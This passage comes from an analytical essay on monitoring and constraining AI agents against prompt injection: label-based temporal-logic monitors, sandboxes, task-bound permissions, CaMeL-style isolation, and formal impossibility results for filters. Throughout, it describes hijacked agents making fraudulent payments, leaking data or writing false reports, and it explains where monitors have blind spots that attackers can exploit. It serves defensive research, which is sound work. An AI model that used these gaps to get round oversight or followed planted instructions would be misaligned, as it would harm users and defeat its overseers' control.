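On average, this labeller gets 98.6% of the 21 events right, which is about as accurate as the better labellers in Alamdari and colleagues' experiments. The monitor still catches only about three quarters of such payments. With 100 earlier events instead of 20, it would catch 33%.

Because the rule accepts an approval "once in the past", one event mislabeled as an approval excuses every payment after it, whereas failing to label a payment hides only that payment. Requiring approvals to name the invoice helps a great deal. If only three of the 20 events concern that invoice, detection rises to about 87%.

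Real errors are often not independent. The keyword list that counted every mention of "Slack" as an approval failed on the same calls each time. If all 20 events were alike, so that the labeller misread either all of them or none, average detection would be about 89%. That is higher than 74%, but the failures would always be on the same kind of run, and anyone who discovered the pattern could rely on it to avoid detection.

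### Formal rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested the whole setup on recorded data, without running any agent. They used MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, to check their keyword labels against the five approval rules.

The logic caused no visible trouble. MonPoly flagged 347 of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark of attacks built from chains of tool calls. A version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness flagged the same 347, and so did an independently developed monitor. The failures came from the labels, the rules or the records.

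On AgentDojo, a little over half of the successful attacks set off an alarm before the final harmful call, and another 17.7% did so only at that call. Of the 54 tool names that Kekatos and colleagues labelled by hand, the keyword program had labelled 47 exactly right. To see how much the labelling mattered, they repeated the AgentDojo test with four sets of labels:

| Labels | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
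|---|---|---|
| Original keyword labels | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Corrected by hand | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Keyword labels plus those found missing by hand | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| No risky label for tools that matched several | 69.0% | 26.0% |

Correcting the labels caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms, because the corrections mostly added risky labels that the keywords had missed, and harmless runs contain risky actions too. AgentDojo doesn't record approvals, and better labelling can't supply them. Kekatos and colleagues concede that a simple keyword filter would reach the same verdicts as the five rules. The test therefore provides little evidence about how temporal logic would perform on data that does record approvals.

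### Tying a payment to its payee

Kekatos and colleagues also tested a rule that uses history AgentDojo does record. It flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data:

$$\Box\,\forall p\,\big(\text{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{known payee}(p)\big)$$

The symbol $\forall p$ means "for every payee $p$", so a record of one payee does not allow a transfer to another. On the banking tasks, the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%, and the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar email rule, which flags only recipients missing from the user's contacts, lowered false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

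The banking figures come from only 25 harmless runs, so the fall from 44% to 24% means six false alarms instead of eleven. Results pooled across all the models in AgentDojo's records are more reliable. Among 700 harmless banking runs, the payee rule removed 75 alarms. It could not have added any, since it flags only transfers that the broader rule also flags. But it missed about 53 more of the 576 attacks in the banking test. An alarm from the payee rule is better evidence of an attack, though an operator who cares most about missed attacks might still prefer the broader rule.

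If a monitor reads provenance from untrusted text, an attacker can forge it. Kekatos and colleagues removed the weakness they tested by trusting only values returned by a lookup the agent had made.

Other useful rules need information that the benchmarks lack. An approval might expire after 24 hours, for example. MonPoly can enforce such a limit, and it did so correctly on logs that Kekatos and colleagues wrote themselves, but AgentDojo's recordings have no timestamps. They propose that agent software record twelve fields for every event:

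- the time, the session and who acted;
- the tool, the kind of action, the object it affected and the recipient;
- the source of the data, and whether that source is trusted;
- an identifier for the approval;
- the state of the affected system before and after.

Agent software already has all of this when it makes a call, so recording it should take little effort. For the invoice assistant, an approval identifier would help more than any improvement in reading the manager's emails, provided that the approval is recorded correctly.

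### What a label throws away

Even a correct label discards detail. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much in *PrefixGuard*, where they trained monitors to predict, partway through a run, whether an agent would fail its task. Because failing a task is not the same as causing harm, the results measure lost information rather than lost safety.

Huang and colleagues compared two neural networks as monitors. One, a small network, received numerical features computed from the full text of each step. The other received labels that the system had learned itself, 16 or 32 of them depending on the benchmark. The comparison used AUPRC, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a monitor ranks the runs in trouble above the rest. Switching to labels lowered the average score on each of the four benchmarks by between 0.36 and 2.38 points.

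That understates the loss for a rule-based monitor. At each step, the network received a probability for every label, so it could still tell a clear case from a borderline one. Huang and colleagues also built a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads one definite label at a time. It kept 90.9% of the network's score on average. Some of the drop comes from the automaton's small number of states, which averaged between 5 and 32, rather than from the labels.

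Training had also shaped the learned labels to predict the outcome, an advantage that a label such as "payment" lacks. Huang and colleagues trained another network on labels made only from the tool's name and the status of the call, and it scored 13 to 22 points below the network that used the full text. The two networks also differed in design and training, so labels do not explain the whole gap. The gap still suggests that the choice of labels matters far more than whether labels are used at all.

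Explicit rules can recover some of the lost detail. Huang and colleagues added a rule to one automaton requiring agents to read data between any two changes. The rule split one group of runs, which had a 13.8% risk of failing within three steps, into three groups with risks of 9.8%, 15.8% and 30.8%. They also checked retail runs against five shop policies and found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. Five of those 21 had never triggered a rejection from the shop's software.

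### Hazards with no label

All of this depends on somebody having thought of the relevant label. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for laboratory robots, whose safety rules come from manuals written for people. A language model translates each rule into a fixed form that lists the substances and actions it covers, the condition to check and the response. For example, a ban on mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite becomes a check on what the destination container already holds, and the monitor blocks the robot from pouring one into the other.

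LabGuard has 15 types of rule. It rejects a translated rule that fits none of the available checks or names a substance missing from the registry. That is better than accepting a rule it cannot enforce, because an operator can review the rejected rules to see what the monitor does not cover. But the hazard remains unmonitored until somebody writes a new check.

Poor translation leaves further gaps. On rules from sources not seen in training, the best version of LabGuard reproduced the annotators' condition exactly only 23.1% of the time. In a simulated laboratory, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8% with its rules, compared with 39.5% with rules from the same model before fine-tuning. Better translation helped, but 23.8% is still a high rate for a laboratory. Yang and colleagues also have an easier labelling problem than most, because the simulator reports what each container holds.

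Office agents have similar gaps. In Kekatos and colleagues' study, 136 of the 483 STAC attacks ended in an action outside the five risky categories, such as changing a calendar or a spam filter. Those actions received no label, so no rule could fire. The harm can also be in a message's content, such as unsafe advice or private information. On R-Judge, a collection of agent records that includes many such cases, the same rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones, which is not much better than chance.

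A monitor could treat every unlabelled action as suspicious, but harmless lookups in these logs are also unlabelled, so the operator would first have to write labels for everything the agent may safely do.

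## The case for limiting what actions can do

Security engineers tend to start from a list of safe actions. They decide in advance what the agent can affect and block everything else, rather than trying to recognise harm. A misread action then does less damage, because the agent can't cause the worst effects whatever label the action gets.

When Anthropic announced auto mode, the software developer Simon Willison asked for a sandbox that sets fixed limits on file access and network connections. "I trust those a whole lot more than prompt-based protections", he wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode's default rules let an agent install any software package that a project already lists. Willison pointed out that these rules would not stop a poisoned update to a listed package, and that attackers had used one that same morning. The label "installing a listed package" would be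 accurate even for the poisoned update. A sandbox would not have detected the poisoned package either, but it would have limited what the package could read and where it could send that data.

### Sandboxes

The sandbox around OpenAI's Codex limits both file and network access, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs both limits. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any secret keys it can read. Without the file limit, it could break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

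A company could sandbox the invoice assistant so that it reaches only the mail server, the accounting package and the bank. If the assistant followed planted instructions to upload the supplier list to an unknown website, the connection would fail. But the sandbox would not stop it from transferring money to a stranger, because the bank is a permitted address.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that where email is allowed, a hijacked agent can also leak sensitive data by putting it in a plausible message. Anthropic's documentation warns more generally that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted exit routes led the company to revise its products' designs.

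Restricting what an agent can do means losing some features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting that limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and switches some features off entirely. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page, in a passage Willison quotes in *OpenAI Help* (2026), that text planted in a stored page can still distort an answer. Anthropic calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability and some tools don't work in isolation at all.

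### Permissions cut to the task

A narrower permission can prevent a transfer to a stranger's account. The assistant gets permission to make one transfer of up to €1,200 to a specific supplier's account, rather than general permission to use the bank.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how much limiting what actions can do helps. They gave two small open models 13 office and industrial tasks, planted hostile instructions in what the models read, and had a fixed program check every call. They also counted how many of 33 working attack variants each check would let through.

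| Check on each call | Variants let through | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 66% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions bound to the task | 1 | 1% | 8% |

The protection did not depend on the model resisting the attack. With the strictest check in place, the larger model still attempted the attacker's call in 84% of runs. It completed 99% of harmless tasks with or without that check. The smaller model's completion rate on harmless tasks rose from 50% to 71% because the check also blocked the model's own mistakes.

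Argument checks also have a labelling problem, because they must recognise every way of writing the same destination. The simple and hardened checks did equally well against the real models, where the planted instructions did not vary the format. When a simulated attacker varied the format over up to 25 attempts, the simple checks failed in 85% of cases and the hardened ones in 31%.

Somebody also has to write the permissions, and they can miss some rules. In another simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues left out rules at random and scored the worst action that a fully compromised model achieved, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 0.69 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being included, and 3.21 at 60%. Rules can also be too strict. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports from field testing that overly narrow policies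 reduce agents' usefulness so much that developers turn the protection off.

### Marking data by its origin

A permission to pay "this supplier's account" is only as safe as the source of the account number. Information-flow control addresses this by tracking data from its source. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that attaches a security mark to each piece of data, passes the mark on to anything derived from that data, and blocks flows that break its rules.

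In the invoice example, an account number from the company's supplier records is marked "trusted" and one from an email is marked "untrusted". The mark stays with the number, and the transfer tool refuses untrusted account numbers. The tool therefore treats the two payments differently, even though they look identical to auto mode's classifier.

Someone has to mark which data is trusted or confidential, though. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tests a system called Fides on AgentDojo, which does not include these marks, so the researchers had to add them. A company would have to do the same for every mailbox, folder and database. If it marks the whole supplier database as trusted and an attacker has edited one entry, the transfer goes through.

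### What watching and halting can enforce

Schneider worked out the limits of such mechanisms in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered any mechanism that monitors a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one, including firewalls and most operating-system protections. Such a mechanism can base its decision only on the steps so far, not on what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

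Write $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ for "the run $\sigma$ is acceptable". Schneider shows that a policy must meet three conditions before such a mechanism can enforce it:

1. The policy judges each run separately. A program with the set of possible runs $\Pi$ complies exactly when $\forall \sigma \in \Pi : \hat{P}(\sigma)$.
2. A run that has become unacceptable stays unacceptable. If $\tau$ is a finite run and $\tau\sigma$ is the same run continued by $\sigma$, then $\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall \sigma : \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$. The program might stop after $\tau$, so the mechanism cannot count on a later step to put things right.
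3. Every unacceptable run goes wrong after finitely many steps. With $\sigma[..i]$ for the first $i$ steps, $\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i : \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens. The approval rule for payments is a safety property, but the duty to pay every invoice isn't, because a late payment can still fulfil it. Some safety properties still can't be enforced by a mechanism. For example, it can't guarantee that nobody waits longer than ten seconds, because it can stop a program but can't stop time from passing.

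Information flow fails the first condition. Whether an email influenced a payment depends on what the assistant would have paid if the email had been different, which a single run cannot show. A mechanism must therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as "no account number taken from an email reaches the transfer tool". This rule also forbids harmless payments, including those where the number in the email is correct. Some of the lost work is therefore due to this theoretical limit rather than careless engineering.

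Schneider also encountered the labelling problem. One of his example rules forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. Two states are enough to track this, but the rule works only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". A sandbox has an advantage because it can check connections at the network boundary, however the program produced them.

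### CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues applied these ideas to agents in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, is the starting point for much of the work that followed. It splits the agent between two models, an arrangement Willison had proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the steps, which would handle an invoice like this:

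1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, checks for approval and pays.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter calls a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
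4. Before each tool call, a fixed policy checks those records and allows or refuses the call.

Text planted in the invoice can change the extracted account number, but it cannot add a step to the program because the planning model never reads that text. The policy in step 4 is meant to catch the changed number. In its headline result, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) note in *NOMOS* that the loss ranged from 3 to 32 points depending on the model.

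CaMeL writes the whole plan before any tool runs, so another program can examine it first. Schneider excluded such analysis from his class and left open how much power it adds. CaMeLoT uses this analysis to check duties as well as prohibitions. For example, it rejects a plan that opens an incident ticket and never resolves it. Nikolaou and colleagues built seven unsafe plans, and CaMeLoT caught all of them, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. This gap was expected because they chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express. Both systems also blocked 17 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks. CaMeLoT can normally send a rejected plan back for repair, but Nikolaou and colleagues turned that off for almost all of this test.

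### Several agents, and agents that click

Two of Schneider's mechanisms run together enforce both policies, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL's guarantee does not carry over when agents are combined. If the invoice assistant summarises an email and puts the summary into its instructions to a separate payments agent, the payments agent trusts everything in those instructions, including any planted text. The paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and stops the first agent from putting data into the instructions.

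Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the attacks were fixed in advance, and that adaptive attackers have beaten every frontier model in large-scale tests.

The loss of useful work was larger. On a separate set of professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered success by 21.6 points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest. Encouragingly, stronger models seem to cope better with planning before they see the data, but their combined loss of about 14 points is still large.

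Agents that operate a screen are harder to restrict. A "send money" tool always does the same thing, but a click might log in, delete a file or confirm a payment, depending on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out branches for everything the screen might show. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, the isolated version solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

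Attackers could no longer add steps, but they could still influence which branch the agent took, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Data-flow policies are hard to write for clicks, so Foerster and colleagues had other models double-check the screen, but the researchers' attacks got past those checks too.

### From a written policy to a fixed gate

Many companies already have written rules about payments. In NOMOS, a language model turns such a document into enforceable rules once, and a simple program then applies them to every call. The translation needs checking. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked the tools that authenticate users. Without automatic checks for such faults, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for a shop could never have worked.

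For AgentDojo's banking tasks, the main rule permits transfers only to payees whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. Yu and colleagues compared the result with other defences on the same tasks and the same model. One of them, Progent, has a language model write new permissions for each request.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
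| Repeating the user's request to the model | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| Removing tools the task seems not to need | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Most of Progent's failures came from requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name an account. NOMOS blocked the attacker in those tasks, but in one of them it also blocked payment of the real bill, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill. This is the overblocking that Schneider's result predicts. There were only 16 harmless tasks, so the 8-point loss could be due to chance.

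Fixed gates can also help an agent do its job. On airline tasks, NOMOS raised the success rate from 39.2% to 47.6%, because a forbidden change often also makes the task fail. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) finds a similar benefit with hand-written gates, but only where the state of the system determines whether an action is allowed. For example, a gate can look up whether a ticket is refundable, but not whether a customer's excuse is believable.

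Letting a model choose the rules during a run brings back some of the risk that limiting actions is meant to reduce. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes agents that cannot generate a call outside their policy. But when a language model selected the policy, attackers who adapted their text still succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios.

### What still needs interpreting

In Aljumaily and colleagues' experiment, all the attacks that still worked under the strictest check belonged to one task, in which the agent was supposed to write a status report on pressure. The agent wrote a false report to the right file. Checking the arguments more closely would not help, because only the content was wrong. The researchers' harm score stays low partly because they rate any file write at 3 out of 10, whatever it contains, which seems lenient for a pressure report that somebody may act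 on.

One proposal is to send such actions to a person for approval whenever the agent has read untrusted data. In simulation, this cut the average harm from a compromised model from 0.69 to 0.26, but required roughly one approval request for every two harmless tasks. With human review and no fixed monitor, the compromised model eventually got a severe action approved every time, by asking repeatedly. Those figures are based on assumptions about how tired reviewers behave, not on tests with people.

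Payments have a similar gap. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, NOMOS let through a payment prompted by the planted text because the agent sent it to a payee already in the transaction history. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250, nearly all of it in a task where the user had only asked a question. Yu and colleagues say that closing the gap would require tying each payment to a request for that specific payment, which they have not tested. For the invoice assistant, something would have to read the manager's email and decide whether it covers invoice 204 at this amount. Auto mode's classifier made most of its mistakes on that kind of question. Here, though, a mistake would send the money to a known supplier, who can be asked to return it.

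## The case that no outside monitor can be complete

A better rule might have caught the payments to known payees that NOMOS let through. Some researchers argue more generally that any monitor outside the agent will miss some harm or block some honest work, however good its rules are.

There are two reasons to think that no outside monitor can be complete. A monitor may never receive the fact that distinguishes a bad payment from a good one, or it may have all the facts and still be unable to compute what they imply. More data can fix the first problem but not the second, because no program can complete the required computation.

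### Two runs with the same labels

Take all the runs an agent could produce, and suppose everyone agrees on which ones are harmful. Write $\ell(\tau)$ for the labels that the labeller assigns to a run $\tau$. A monitor that reads only labels is a function $m$ that maps each sequence of labels to "allow" or "block". Call the monitor exact if it blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one. Then:

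> An exact monitor exists if and only if no harmful run has the same labels as a harmless run.

To prove this, suppose a harmful run $h$ and a harmless run $g$ have the same labels. Then $m(\ell(h)) = m(\ell(g))$, so the monitor blocks both or neither and is wrong about one of them. Now suppose there is no such pair, and let the monitor block a sequence of labels exactly when some harmful run produces it. This monitor blocks every harmful run. It never blocks a harmless run, because that run would have the same labels as a harmful one.

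For a monitor that decides before each action, "run" means the trace up to and including the pending action. Randomizing the decision doesn't help, because a monitor that blocks a shared sequence with probability $p$ misses $h$ with probability $1-p$ and wrongly blocks $g$ with probability $p$, so the two error probabilities add up to 1.

Kekatos and colleagues describe one such pair, two AgentDojo runs with the same three calls but different payees. The proof also covers monitors that read more than labels, since $\ell(\tau)$ can stand for anything the monitor reads, including the full text of the trace. If a fraudster has changed a supplier's account number in the company's own records, the trace of the fraudulent payment may match an honest one word for word.

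### What finer labels buy

Suppose the invoice assistant makes 1,000 payments, of which 20 are bad, and the monitor receives the same labels every time. If it treats them all alike, it either blocks 980 good payments or misses 20 bad ones. It could block half the payments at random, which would stop about 10 bad ones and 490 good ones. Whatever share it blocks, it stops on average 49 good payments for every bad one.

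Now split the label according to whether the company has paid this payee before, and suppose the payments divide like this:

| Label | Good payments | Bad payments |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a known payee | 898 | 2 |
| Payment to a new payee | 82 | 18 |

Blocking only the new payees stops 18 of the 20 bad payments and 82 good ones. To compare the options, suppose that missing a bad payment costs as much as wrongly blocking $c$ good ones. If label $s$ covers $g_s$ good payments and $b_s$ bad ones, the lowest cost that a fixed choice for each label can achieve is

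$$\sum_s \min(g_s,\; c\,b_s)$$

With $c = 10$, this is 200 for the single label and 102 for the two finer labels. Splitting a label never raises the minimum, because the operator can always treat both new labels the same way as the original.

But something has to assign the finer labels. A program can label a payment by looking up whether the payee is known. A label such as "payment the manager agreed to" would separate good payments from bad ones much better, but assigning it requires interpreting the manager's email, and labels were meant to make that interpretation unnecessary for the monitor.

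At the extreme, every run could have its own label. No harmful run would then share a label with a harmless one, but the rules would have to list the harmful runs one by one. Labels are useful because they group runs, so the designer has to find groups that contain only harmful runs or only harmless ones.

### Faults that nobody can see

Control engineers worked on the same problem in heating and ventilation systems in the 1990s. A valve can get stuck where nobody can easily reach it, so a computer has to infer the fault from a few sensors. Sampath and colleagues (1995) defined a fault as diagnosable if the computer can detect every occurrence with certainty within a bounded number of later events, as Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018) explain in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*.

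Formally, let $P$ erase the events that the sensors cannot observe. A fault $f$ is diagnosable if there is a number $n$ such that, for every run $s$ containing $f$, every continuation $t$ of at least $n$ events and every possible run $\omega$,

$$P(\omega) = P(st) \;\Rightarrow\; f \in \omega$$

Once enough events have followed the fault, every run that produces the same sensor readings also contains the fault. If "fault" means a harmful action and $P$ is the labelling, this is the condition for an exact monitor, except that it allows a delay.

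The delay matters for payments. Suppose a supplier sends a reminder if and only if an invoice goes unpaid. A reminder after the transfer then proves that the money didn't reach the supplier, so the fault is diagnosable. But a monitor that must decide before the transfer can't use the reminder. Diagnosability is a sensible standard for audits and reversible actions, but it is too weak for most bank transfers.

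A computer can test whether a system is diagnosable. Lafortune and colleagues describe a method that two groups found independently in the early 2000s. It runs two copies of a system's model side by side and searches for a run with the fault and a run without it that produce the same observations. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. A company with a finite model of its process could use the method to test its labels before relying on them. Such a model seems realistic for the stages an invoice goes through, but not for everything an agent might write in an email.

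Privacy researchers, by contrast, want systems to be opaque, meaning that an observer can never be sure that something secret has happened. Lafortune and colleagues describe opacity as a strong form of non-diagnosability. A design that hides users' activity from outsiders can therefore also hide harm from a monitor that sees no more than outsiders do.

### What no program can decide about programs

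The exact monitor in the proof blocks the label sequences that harmful runs produce, but the proof doesn't include a method for computing those sequences. Computing them is hard when agents write and run code. For example, a monitor that can read every line of a script might still have to determine whether running it would ever delete the supplier records.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly answer, for every program, a question about what the program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs. It does not apply to questions about how a program's text looks.

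The argument builds on the halting problem. Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, shows how to extend this to harmful behaviour, and the same steps work for the supplier records:

1. Take any program and redirect its file changes to a temporary copy, so that it cannot touch the real records.
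2. Add an instruction at the end that deletes the real records.
3. The combined program now deletes the records exactly when the original program stops.

A checker that was always right about deletion would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, made a more direct argument about programs that copy themselves into other programs. If a perfect virus detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the verdict is "not a virus", so either verdict would be wrong. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs this with another classic result, that undetectable viruses exist.

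Cohen argued that watching behaviour doesn't avoid the problem, because viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs. Under Cohen's definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus. Evans, however, sees no theoretical reason why a behavioural detector couldn't be perfect, provided somebody can define malicious behaviour precisely enough.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) help reconcile these positions in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They call a policy decidable if some algorithm always determines correctly whether an output violates it. They prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a decidable policy always has an error-free filter and an undecidable one never does. Under an undecidable policy, each possible filter gets infinitely many outputs wrong, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely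 many permitted outputs.

They then consider a monitor that watches a program run. This monitor can be exact if the harm is an action on a fixed list and the monitor can see and stop every action. No checker can always tell from a script's text whether it will call the bank's transfer tool, but a gate at the tool can stop every transfer. This supports limiting what actions can do.

The difficulty returns when the harm is in the content an action delivers, as with the false pressure report in Aljumaily and colleagues' experiment, or when a legitimate action and a harmful one look alike. Cohen's compiler and a virus both modify a program, so a list of forbidden actions cannot allow one and block the other. A gate can identify and stop every transfer without error, but it then blocks the 980 good payments too.

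Real systems also differ from the theory in being finite. A model stops after a certain number of tokens, and for outputs of bounded length an exact filter always exists, because a finite table could hold every correct verdict. But Amer and colleagues show that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the right filter for every length. The halting problem is likewise solvable in principle for a computer with finite memory, but even the 16-kilobyte machine in Evans's example has $2^{131{,}072}$ possible memory states, far too many to work through. For real systems, then, the obstacle is usually the amount of computation an exact answer would take.

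### Filters that cannot afford the answer

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove results about how much computation filtering takes. They consider an operator who doesn't trust a language model and filters its prompts or outputs. While training the filter, the operator can query the model but cannot inspect its weights. The filter must also let ordinary prompts through, which rules out a filter that rejects everything.

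| Type of filter | What Ball and colleagues prove | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects prompts, and runs much faster than the model | For some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell from ordinary ones | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Rejects prompts, and runs in any polynomial time | The same, if the model and the attacker share a secret key | One-way functions exist |
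| Rejects prompts, and runs in any polynomial time | The same, if the model has a public key that the attacker can use | Public-key encryption exists |
| Rejects outputs, and may run for longer than the model | For every model there is another of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's harmful outputs look like the first model's outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Edits prompts in permitted ways | For some models, harmful prompts still work after the edits | A watermark exists that survives the same edits |

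A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a long series of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it. Cryptographers commonly assume that all three exist, but the formal proofs of both time-lock results use a specific puzzle from 1996, which quantum algorithms can break. Ball and colleagues leave open whether the main prompt result holds for time-lock puzzles in general.

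That result covers fewer filters than its summary suggests. If the model takes about $t$ steps, the formal theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$, for some $\varepsilon$ below 1. It doesn't cover a filter that always needs a fixed fraction of the model's time, such as a hundredth, because $t/100$ eventually exceeds $t^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller language model that reviews the agent's work may be a filter like this, and the theorem wouldn't directly apply to it. The results with keys cover much stronger filters, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

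The prompt results also prove only that such models exist, not that any model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way. They reply that weaknesses that looked contrived have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That is a good reason to take the results seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such a model is.

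Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They also argue that a filter much weaker than the model can miss harm, but that if the filter is as capable as the model, the operator has to align the filter too and might as well use it in place of the untrusted model.

I think this dismisses strong filters too quickly. An operator can take two equally capable models, give tools to only one, and have the other review its actions. An attacker then has to mislead both models, which may read different inputs. This can be safer than using either model alone, though the monitoring is still incomplete.

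The proofs also don't establish that checks inside the model would succeed where outside filters fail. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues for such checks because an injected instruction takes effect inside the model before any filter checks the output. It accepts that external guards are the best option for anyone with only black-box access, including most companies that rent a model. Amer and colleagues caution that readings from a model's internals are evidence about a particular system, not a general guarantee.

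### A dispute over the standard of harm

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) object that the theorem on output filters changes the standard of harm along with the model, and that it relies on a judge of harm that the filter cannot consult. Their framework first requires a system to behave as specified when nobody is attacking it. A model that hides harm in its answers to innocent prompts already fails that requirement.

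The objection is fair for a written rule such as "pay only known payees", which stays the same whichever model is running. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem concerns harder cases, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The objection seems weaker there, because nobody can write down the full standard in advance. The old and new standards in the theorem also agree on almost everything the original model would write.

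Villa and colleagues also have a more encouraging result. They split a system into a "creative" part that proposes answers and a "boring" part that filters them, and prove that the whole is secure if both parts are. Like TRAC's guarantee, this depends on a component that may not be available, here a reliable judge of harm. They accept that the filter may have to be about as complex as the model, so their practical conclusion is fairly close to that of Ball and colleagues.

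### What an incomplete monitor can still do

These results still allow a monitor to catch every harmful action if it can block some harmless ones. Even if it wrongly blocks infinitely many outputs, they may make up only a tiny share of ordinary use. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of use and any target above zero, some filter blocks every harmful output and keeps the probability of wrongly blocking an output below the target. The filter allows only a finite list of outputs known to be safe, chosen to cover nearly everything people ask for. No single algorithm can build such lists for an undecidable policy, so someone has to check the entries another way.

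A company can do something similar by limiting its invoice assistant to payees the company has verified. If the assistant wrongly refuses a payment, a person can release it after a short delay. Other refusals do more harm. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter may withhold a warning or a remedy that somebody needs. Cohen expected cautious systems to become less and less usable for sharing and to drift towards complete isolation, because they restrict information whenever they cannot rule out damage.

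Good average accuracy doesn't protect an operator against attackers, who choose the cases that the monitor gets wrong. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of uses come from an attacker, who gets past the monitor with probability $\sigma$ and then causes a loss of at least $\lambda$. Amer and colleagues note that the expected loss per use is at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

If one payment request in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and takes at least €10,000 with each success, the company loses at least €5 per request on average, however well the monitor handles honest requests. Reducing the attacker's success rate to 10% lowers that minimum to €1, even though the monitor is still incomplete.

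Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in its August experiment. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker would need about nine tries on average to succeed, and about eight of them would raise an alarm. If the operator suspended the agent at the first alarm, the attacker would succeed 11% of the time.

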